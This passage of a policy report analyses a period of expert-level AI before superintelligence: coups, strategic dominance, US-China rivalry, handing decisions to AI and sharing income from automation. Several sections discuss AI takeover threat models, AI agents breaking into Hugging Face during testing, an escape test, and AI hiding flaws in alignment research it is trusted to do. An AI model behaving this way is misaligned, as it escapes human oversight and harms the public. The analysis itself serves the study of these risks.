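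Coups may be harder than this suggests, for several reasons. As long as armies consist mostly of people, someone with only a very clever AI still has to get armed people to obey. The AI might help persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But persuading a colonel to commit treason is much harder than persuading a stranger to donate, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI has become little better at persuasion in 2026, at least compared with its progress elsewhere.

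Rival companies would also make it harder for one company to seize control. If an army bought its systems equally from four independent companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only a quarter of them, and the rest could resist. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend buying from several suppliers, as well as auditing systems for hidden loyalties and sharing the best AI among several groups. Using several suppliers works less well if they all build on the same model, or if one system can hack the others.

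The people planning a coup would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried to seize power this way would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take the power for itself, since they couldn't easily use other people to control it. This might deter a careful dictator, but a reckless one would go ahead and put everyone else in greater danger.

Given these objections, a successful coup is unlikely in the first year of the window in a country with strong courts and several AI suppliers. The objections are much weaker after five years and hardly apply where one leader already controls the army and the only approved AI company.

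### Would a lead become dominance?

A single company or state could also gain control by getting so far ahead that the rest of the world together couldn't stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that, contrary to a common assumption, this could happen without a sudden takeoff, because a lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is faster.

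Suppose the leader's software is always six months ahead. The table shows how much more efficient it is than the nearest rival's.

| Time for software efficiency to double | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| 4.5 months, about the current pace | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

With equal numbers of chips, a 64-fold advantage in efficiency could mean running 64 times as many AI workers. A lead in time that hardly matters today could therefore become overwhelming without getting any longer.

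The usual reply is that leads shrink when most ideas spread. Rivals read the same papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so the leader is only ahead on the ideas it keeps secret. If efficiency doubles ten times and 80% of the progress comes from ideas that everyone soon has, the leader has two doublings that its rival lacks, which makes it four times as efficient. It would be 32 times as efficient if half of the progress stayed secret, and about 1,000 times as efficient if all of it did.

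Which of these is closest depends on how research changes once AI does it. Human researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, which AIs doing research would not do. A company could also stop publishing or keep its best model for internal use, and either would slow the spread of ideas just as progress sped up. Theft would spread ideas faster. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that security at the leading companies is not strong enough, and that very powerful systems or the techniques for building them would quite likely leak if a company tried to withhold them. A thief who copied the finished model would gain the benefit of years of secret ideas overnight, and would then be limited mainly by chips.

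The gaps among the top American AI companies are currently small. According to Mowshowitz, in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61.

Open models, which anyone can download, are much further behind, and the best of them are Chinese. In September, Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of the other open models it was compared with (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). The top closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58 on Artificial Analysis' page that month. Two months later, Mowshowitz still described the gap as very large, with no open model in Fable's class. A gap in points is hard to convert into months, and the top companies' real lead could be bigger because public scores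 leave out unreleased models.

These figures suggest that no American company is close to dominating the others, while the United States might have a useful lead over China. Turning such a lead into dominance before ASI exists would still be hard. Better software can design a weapon in days, but factories have to build it, and Binder estimates that even a fully automated economy would take about a year to double its output. A rival with nuclear weapons can also deter the leader without matching it. Dominating a single country would be much easier, because the leader may already control the army, and its opponents have no missiles to deter it with.

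### Rivalry between states

Governments may act as if dominance were possible even if it isn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the other side could win, the race could start a war, or both sides could lose control of AI.

Policymakers in Washington can easily overlook the first. In 2024 a commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but nothing guarantees that the United States would succeed. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American race might provoke China into joining it.

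War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments might look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side had already broken into its computer systems.

A standard argument from the study of war shows why this matters. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each 5. If both agree that each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 45 from fighting, so an even split is better for both. If each thinks its own chance is 60%, each expects 55. No division of 100 gives both 55, so at least one prefers to fight. With those beliefs, both would accept an even split only if war cost each at least 10.

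Fear about the future could have the same effect. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, leaving the enemy unable to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Other analysts think espionage would soon erase any advantage. Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear may be unjustified, but governments that shared it would still be quick to attack in a crisis.

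This kind of rivalry also affects who holds control at home, because it gives presidents and generals a reason to take over AI companies and everyone a reason to speed up decisions by leaving them to machines. Weaker states that are losing ground might even automate the launch of nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Each side would then accept less human control than it wanted because it feared that the other had accepted even less, and the race could end with neither side in charge.

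### Could AI systems take control before superintelligence exists?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to take control if there are enough of them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they would be a very large, well-coordinated population inside the systems that people rely on.

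More recent estimates for a single company's chips, described in earlier sections, are lower, at tens of millions of workers, but that is still more people than any army has. The argument depends mainly on two other assumptions, that the copies would share a goal and coordinate without anyone noticing, and that they could act in the physical world. For most of a short window, people would still run the power stations, repair the data centres and carry the weapons. AI systems trying to seize power would have to deceive or pay many of these people, or wait for robots.

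Christiano is much more worried about the next few years than he used to be. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of lectures he gave in Toronto in November, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

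He gives several figures, on different conditions.

| What Christiano estimated | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year (September) | 4% |
| Catastrophic loss of control within three years (September) | 15% |
| Takeover within one year (November) | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Superintelligence within one year if nobody slows down (November) | About one in three |
| Takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can (November) | About even |

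Christiano says any such number is subjective, since there is no model or set of past cases to calculate it from. Several recent developments made him more worried. Infobae reports his claim that AI now completes about 40% of a set of freelance projects acceptably, up from less than 2% a year ago. He is probably referring to the Remote Labor Index, where the best score in mid-2026 was under 16%. He also thinks AI made more progress in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and he expects something similar in AI research. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident resembled a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

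In the second lecture he discussed the advantages AI would have in hacking, politics, weapons and the use of robots. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he imagines billions of systems that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at everything. Those systems would be superintelligent by this report's definition, so most of the risk he describes would come after the window, or in a takeoff without one. His warning is mainly a reason to doubt that there will be a long window, and is weaker evidence that AI could take over while it was still no better than human experts.

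One part of his case does apply before ASI. He expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they need AI to check other AI. People could gradually lose control this way without any conflict. They could still switch the systems off for a while, but doing so would cause more economic damage as more of the economy came to depend on them, and a country that did it alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

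Sceptics disagree with Christiano about different things. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Gary Marcus, who writes about AI, accepts that it could make cyber attacks and biological weapons more dangerous, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. That doesn't fully answer Christiano, because AI could take control without killing everyone. Ege Erdil is sceptical about the speed. In late November, Patel hosted a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Neither thought this difference changed the conclusion that the world needs a plan.

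They also disagreed about how AI systems that vastly outnumbered people would treat them, and about how much it matters that most of today's systems seem fairly nice. Current behaviour is some evidence, but it comes from systems that people can still retrain or switch off. A system that behaves well now might behave differently once nobody can correct it, which is hard to test in advance.

An outright takeover by AI that is no better than human experts seems unlikely in a short window, because such systems would need too much human help. The risk would be higher if the window lasted five years or more, robots were plentiful, and AI systems checked each other's work.

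### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control on purpose, or because nobody stops it. Ball calls the expectation that they will "the silent consensus". In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his October 2026 Harvard lecture and presented as his own view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even with AI to help them. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout the economy, competition leads people to give up their primacy over it. The result might be comfortable or terrible, but human primacy ends either way, and Ball thinks people should refuse to accept that.

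In late November the argument became a dispute between companies. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this. Amodei replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

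Amodei distinguishes between AI governing the world and AI doing particular tasks. He thinks it is often good for AI to design a cancer drug or write a whole program, but he would limit its use in building the next generation of AI and might slow some automation to give workers time to adapt. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had both spoken out that month against giving up control to AI.

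Amodei's distinction is unclear except at the extremes, because much of governing consists of tasks. Deciding a benefit claim is a task, and an AI that decides every claim is running a large part of the ministry. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not change this. An official who approves 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so the AI in effect decides, even though the official has the legal authority.

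Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better to offer. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use trustworthy AI to monitor the rest and keep untrustworthy systems from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. The only plan he knows of that would be better than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

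Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already answered on everyone's behalf. Amodei told CBS in September that "one single government could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company", and suggested some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he thought would take years to set up. If the window is short, governments would have to start before it opens to have that oversight ready in time.

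Ball's remedy is meant to keep people in control of AI, but it could give very few people control over everyone else. According to *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile article in The Harvard Salient, he would put clearer limits on what AI systems can do, restrict some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The article objects that this would create a monopoly. These measures would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

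## Would those in power use the time, and for what?

A window of a year or more would give governments and AI companies time to protect people's incomes, stop anyone from seizing power and prepare for superintelligence. Whether they used it would depend partly on how the window affected the people in charge.

### The incentive to wait

People with a lot of capital or political power would lose little if machines replaced 90% of workers. As long as someone enforces property rights and people still make the decisions, owners could gain a great deal from the economic boom, and politicians would govern a richer country. They also make most decisions about AI policy, so it would be no surprise if they chose policies that made them richer and more powerful while most people lost their income and influence. They might not take the risks of AI seriously until they thought AI was likely to kill them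 personally.

The same reasoning affects how to interpret what politicians say. When JD Vance, now the US vice president, said that AI would never replace human beings, he may have believed it. Or he may have expected AI to replace many people but not him, and either not believed in superintelligence or assumed he could control it. Reading statements this way makes the argument hard to test, because reassurances and warnings can both seem to confirm it.

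The argument also depends on someone enforcing property rights. Whoever controls the police and the army, or the AI systems that replace them, could take the owners' wealth as easily as protect it. The other 90% of people might stop respecting ownership that exists only on paper. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to share some of their gains, but only while the public can act together. Acting together would be hard if AI systems controlled most of what people read, or if robots did the policing.

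Even a completely selfish owner might want to slow down if superintelligence was likely to follow. Suppose an owner expects to make $50 million during the window, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the superintelligence at the end of it will kill everyone. Going ahead makes sense only if the owner values their own life at less than $500 million.

The calculation changes if rivals will go ahead anyway. If one owner's restraint would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it makes sense only for someone who values their life at more than $50 billion. Fear of death may therefore not make anyone stop alone, but it gives people in power a reason to ask for a slowdown that binds everyone.

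### What people in power did in 2026

The heads of the AI companies asked for roughly that. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. The news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

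These appeals partly fit the argument. Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten the companies' owners as much as anyone. But a slowdown would also delay their profits, so people who cared only about money would be unlikely to ask for one.

The companies' actions since then have been less impressive than their statements. OpenAI proposed that all companies publish how quickly their models are getting better at predicting text, to measure the pace of progress. That would make a slowdown easier to check, but wouldn't itself slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Google had both released new top models by late November.

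Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax". His remarks fit the argument, since he sees a danger to business but none to himself. They would be equally consistent with his having no selfish motive and not believing the warnings.

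On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long and voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the checks. These dangers threaten rich people along with everyone else, but none of the commitments concerns the loss of jobs or incomes, which would mainly hurt people who are not rich.

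Trump's treatment of individual companies gives mixed evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a scandal, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trump lobbied the board directly and that it reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. A president who believes AI drives the stock market has a strong reason to protect the people who own AI.

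But in June, the same administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The controls drew a lawsuit and objections from both parties in Congress (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the government lifted them by the end of the month. A government that served only owners would not have imposed the controls, though it might well have lifted them that quickly.

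Trump's agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November fits the argument better. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This rule would be valuable if both sides kept it. It also serves both men's interests, because letting a machine start wars would mean giving up some of their own power.

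They have agreed on little else. Trump told other leaders at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The two governments had also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would have to make its own companies report such incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

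### Congress and the voters

Members of Congress fit the argument least well. Many of them are powerful, and they acted before they felt personally in danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

They have an electoral motive. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The argument therefore needs correcting, because powerful people also respond to threats to their position,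 such as losing an election. But the public can use that threat only while elections still decide who governs.

Even so, Congress has paid far more attention to hacking and weapons than to lost wages. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that defined a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, which would not cover loss of income even if it affected half the country.

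The bills that do deal with work are modest. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. Senator Mike Rounds has proposed a commission to study the future of the economy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both proposals. Retraining would help few people after the 90% point.

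The new Congress may also achieve less than the election result suggests. Trump can veto its bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A pettier obstacle is that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work.

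### What can a government do in a year?

Governments can act very quickly when an official already has the necessary power, or when everyone can see the emergency. Otherwise they usually take longer than a year.

| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US limit on China's access to AI chips in other countries | Rule issued 16 November 2026 | In force 19 November | 3 days |
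| US pandemic payments | Emergency declared 13 March 2020 | First payments in mid-April | About a month |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027 | 4 months |
| US frontier AI safety bill | Draft published 4 June 2026 | Sponsor still rewriting it in November | Over 5 months, unfinished |
| Audits of AI companies in Illinois | Law in place by September 2026 | Audits start in 2028 | At least 15 months |
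| EU rules for high-risk AI | Proposed in April 2021 | Apply from December 2027 | Over 6½ years |

The accord's deadline comes from iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the European rules, some of which apply only from August 2028.

The pandemic payments are the most encouraging case. Congress approved up to $1,200 for each adult two weeks after the president declared an emergency, and the tax authorities already had bank details for many recipients. If unemployment jumped during the window, the government could do the same. But those payments were temporary, and the government borrowed the money. A permanent income funded by taxing the owners of AI would have powerful opponents, who would be growing richer while Congress debated it.

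The safety bill shows how slowly Congress works without an emergency that everyone recognises. The June draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House had not voted on any of them by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, was still waiting for a hearing. One of its two main sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without the other.

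Laws can also expire at the wrong time. The June draft's requirements for audits and safety reports would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they had started in 2027, they would have lapsed in 2030, a year too soon for a window that opened in 2031. For those three years, the draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, though states may well act faster than Congress. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

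The proposed fines might also have been too small to matter. At $1 million a day, one year-long violation would cost $365 million. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company just above the draft's $500 million threshold, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion.

### What has to come first

These cases suggest preparing powers in advance and using them once the window opens. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Passing such a law could take years, but using it might take a few days. A president could also use this power to shut down every AI company except a friendly one, so Congress would need to decide beforehand who could review the orders.

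Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more general reason to prepare. AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up people and institutions. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. AI advisers could help leaders decide more quickly, but the leaders would still have to read the advice, and elections would be held no sooner.

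Agreements to share power also have to come first because a side that is likely to win has less reason to sign. Suppose two companies each have an even chance of dominating an industry, which would be worth $100 billion to the winner. Agreeing to an even split would give each $50 billion for certain, so both have reason to sign. Once one of them has a 95% chance of winning, its expected gain without an agreement is $95 billion, and it would probably refuse an even split. The same applies between countries, and between owners and workers.

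| Measure | When | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements to share power | Before the window | The side that gets ahead loses its reason to sign |
| A public stake in AI companies | Before | The shares may soon cost much more, and their owners will have more influence |
| Auditors, and a legal power to halt dangerous work | Before | Setting them up takes a year or more |
| Limits on AI in the police and army | Before | Whoever controls the machines could ignore a later law |
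| Emergency payments | Within it | Governments have done this in a month |
| Higher rates for existing taxes | Within it | The tax office already collects them |
| Rules that keep people in particular jobs | Within it | Regulators could start with the jobs under most threat |

A superintelligence ban would also have to come before ASI, but its wording could affect the window. WLRN quotes a summary of the Sanders and Casar proposal that counts systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" as superintelligence. AI good enough for most desk work might come close to that. Regulators could keep the window from opening at all by applying the ban early, or make it very long by applying the ban only to much more capable systems.

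### Ways of sharing the income

Economists have proposed several ways to share the income from automation with people who lose their wages. Growiec and colleagues compare the main ones in a single model.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount without conditions. No country has made one permanent, but trials have generally found that people work only slightly less and feel more secure. How much it reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. If everyone received $20,000 and paid $20,000 more in tax, inequality would not change.

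With universal basic capital, people receive a share of the income from capital instead of a fixed payment. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest spreading shares in AI companies widely. Mark Garman proposes requiring large companies to give part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue everyone equal "supershares". Growiec and colleagues add that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because people who had just lost their jobs might otherwise sell them to the rich.

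Other proposals would tax the machines or their owners. Trammell and Patel favour a general tax on capital income, Charles Jones suggests taxing AI chips, and several economists have proposed a tax on the tokens that AI models process. Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that countries limit how many robots and chips companies may produce, auction permits for them, and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to buy the permits before building the robots or chips, which makes the scheme harder to evade than a tax on profits.

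Suppose capital earns $100,000 a year for each resident. A 30% tax on that income could pay everyone $30,000, and so could a public fund that owned 30% of the capital. If capital income then doubled, both could pay $60,000. A basic income fixed at $30,000 would be less than 4% of capital income after three doublings. To keep up, it would have to rise with capital income, and owners would lobby against that every year. A public fund avoids this conflict because its income grows automatically.

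Growiec and colleagues conclude that basic capital, or a basic income funded by a capital tax, would reduce inequality most reliably. They rank the token tax last because they expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of chips and robots rather than the owners of software.

That ranking describes the long run, however. Early on, the share going to AI software could rise sharply, and its ownership is even more concentrated than that of other capital. In the same model, a token tax might then reduce inequality more than a capital tax. Early effects matter most in a window of two or three years, so a token tax could be a sensible temporary measure. The main difficulty would be that AI companies could reduce their tax by putting a lower price on their software.

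A consumption tax could also work for a few years. Korinek and Lockwood favour it for the transition because it does not discourage investment. It usually takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, so the government would have to return most of the money to the poor. The tax would also raise less and less revenue if machines used much of the output to build more machines.

Owners can avoid taxes on capital by moving it abroad. International cooperation would help but might take longer than the time available. Garman suggests basing each company's contribution to the public fund on its sales within the country. This might also be the best option for countries with few AI companies of their own, because a foreign company that wanted to sell there would have to contribute.

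### What if the state has already changed?

All these schemes need a government that can collect money from the owners of machines and is willing to pass it on. A government might become unable to collect if the companies grew too powerful, or unwilling to pay if it no longer needed its citizens' support.

| Proposal | If companies can defy the government | If the government can ignore its citizens |
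| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic income | It can't raise the money | It cuts the payments or reserves them for loyal people |
| Public shares in AI companies | Companies move profits to a firm in which the public has no stake | It keeps the dividends |
| Tax on capital or chips | Owners refuse to pay and threaten to switch off services | It spends the revenue on itself |
| Token tax | Companies report fewer tokens than they sell | It spends the revenue on itself |
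| Permits for chips and robots | Companies build without them | It gives them to its allies |

Public shares seem somewhat safer than the others. A ruler could end a basic income by leaving it out of next year's budget, but taking people's shares would mean confiscating something they already owned. That might provoke more resistance, and independent courts could stop it. If the courts were no longer independent, shares would be no safer than the others.

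Income could also go to AI systems that control their own money. Growiec and colleagues treat this like foreign ownership, since people in the country lose the income either way. Inequality between people might fall, because the rich would lose more than the poor. A government that judged its policy only by inequality could think it was succeeding while nearly everyone became poorer.

### Would a longer window make superintelligence safer?

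The extra time could help because people would see warning signs before superintelligence existed, engineers could practise on weaker systems, and AI could work on the alignment problem. But people would have to respond to the warnings, and the systems would have to behave well enough to be useful.

Politicians can respond to a warning within days but take much longer to pass a law, as events in July 2026 show. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day. Two days later, two House members introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Both bills were still proposals when Congress began preparing for its new session. If a similar warning came six months before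 superintelligence, Congress would probably introduce many bills but pass none of them in time.

A long run of small incidents could also have the opposite effect. If AI systems kept breaking into computers without causing lasting harm, people might get used to it and dismiss anyone who still worried.

Practising on weaker systems is useful because mistakes are usually reversible. For example, Anthropic now has a test called Siren, which checks whether AI agents try to escape from 26 closed test environments when tempted. Engineers who improve a system in small steps can also compare each version with one they already understand.

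But the risks of small steps still add up. If each of 20 successive versions had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk would be about 18%. Small steps are safer than one large jump only if people learn enough from each to make the next less risky. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at a group that supports audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If that continues, each step could be riskier than the last.

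The AI workforce might be the greatest benefit of the window. By the earlier estimate, 1% of OpenAI's chips could do the work of 200,000 alignment researchers, far more than work on alignment now. Systems at the level of human experts would also be easier to check than a superintelligence, so the window might be the best time to use them.

Checking their work would still be a problem. If each of the 200,000 wrote one report a month, they would produce 2.4 million a year. A thousand human experts who each checked two a week could check about 4% of them. People would have to let AI check the rest, and a system with a flaw in its own alignment might hide it in this kind of research. Experiments that people can repeat themselves would help, but they can't answer every important question.

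If the window is short, companies could make up for some of the missing time by devoting more of their chips to alignment research. A company that devoted 10% of its chips for three months would do as much as one that devoted 2.5% for a year, if both had the same number of chips and no step took a fixed amount of time. But those chips would have to be taken away from customers or from building the next model. The incentive problem applies here too, because the first company to do this might fall behind.

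A long window has its own dangers. Suppose the best closed models reach expert level when the window opens, and open models reach it a year later. If superintelligence arrives after six months, nobody can download an expert-level system before then. If it arrives after three years, terrorists and criminals have two years to use one. Better defences might appear in that time too, but hospitals and water companies would have to install them, and many organisations are slow to fix even known weaknesses.

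People would also come to depend more on AI, and rivalry between countries would last longer. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says talks between the United States and China on AI safety have probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the two countries to retaliate against each other more after the new Congress meets in January. Extra years would give them more chances to either reach an agreement or fall out.

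Two or three years would probably be safer than two or three months, because little described here beyond emergency payments and some hurried alignment research could happen in a few months. It is much less clear that ten years would be safer than three. After ten years, expert-level AI would probably be everywhere, and the public might have lost much of its power to insist on caution.

Extra time would help alignment research most just before superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI does as much research as people, its total research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of a year's AI research would happen in the last three months. A short delay at the end could therefore add more research than a much longer one at the start, but that is also when the leading company would have the most to gain from carrying on.
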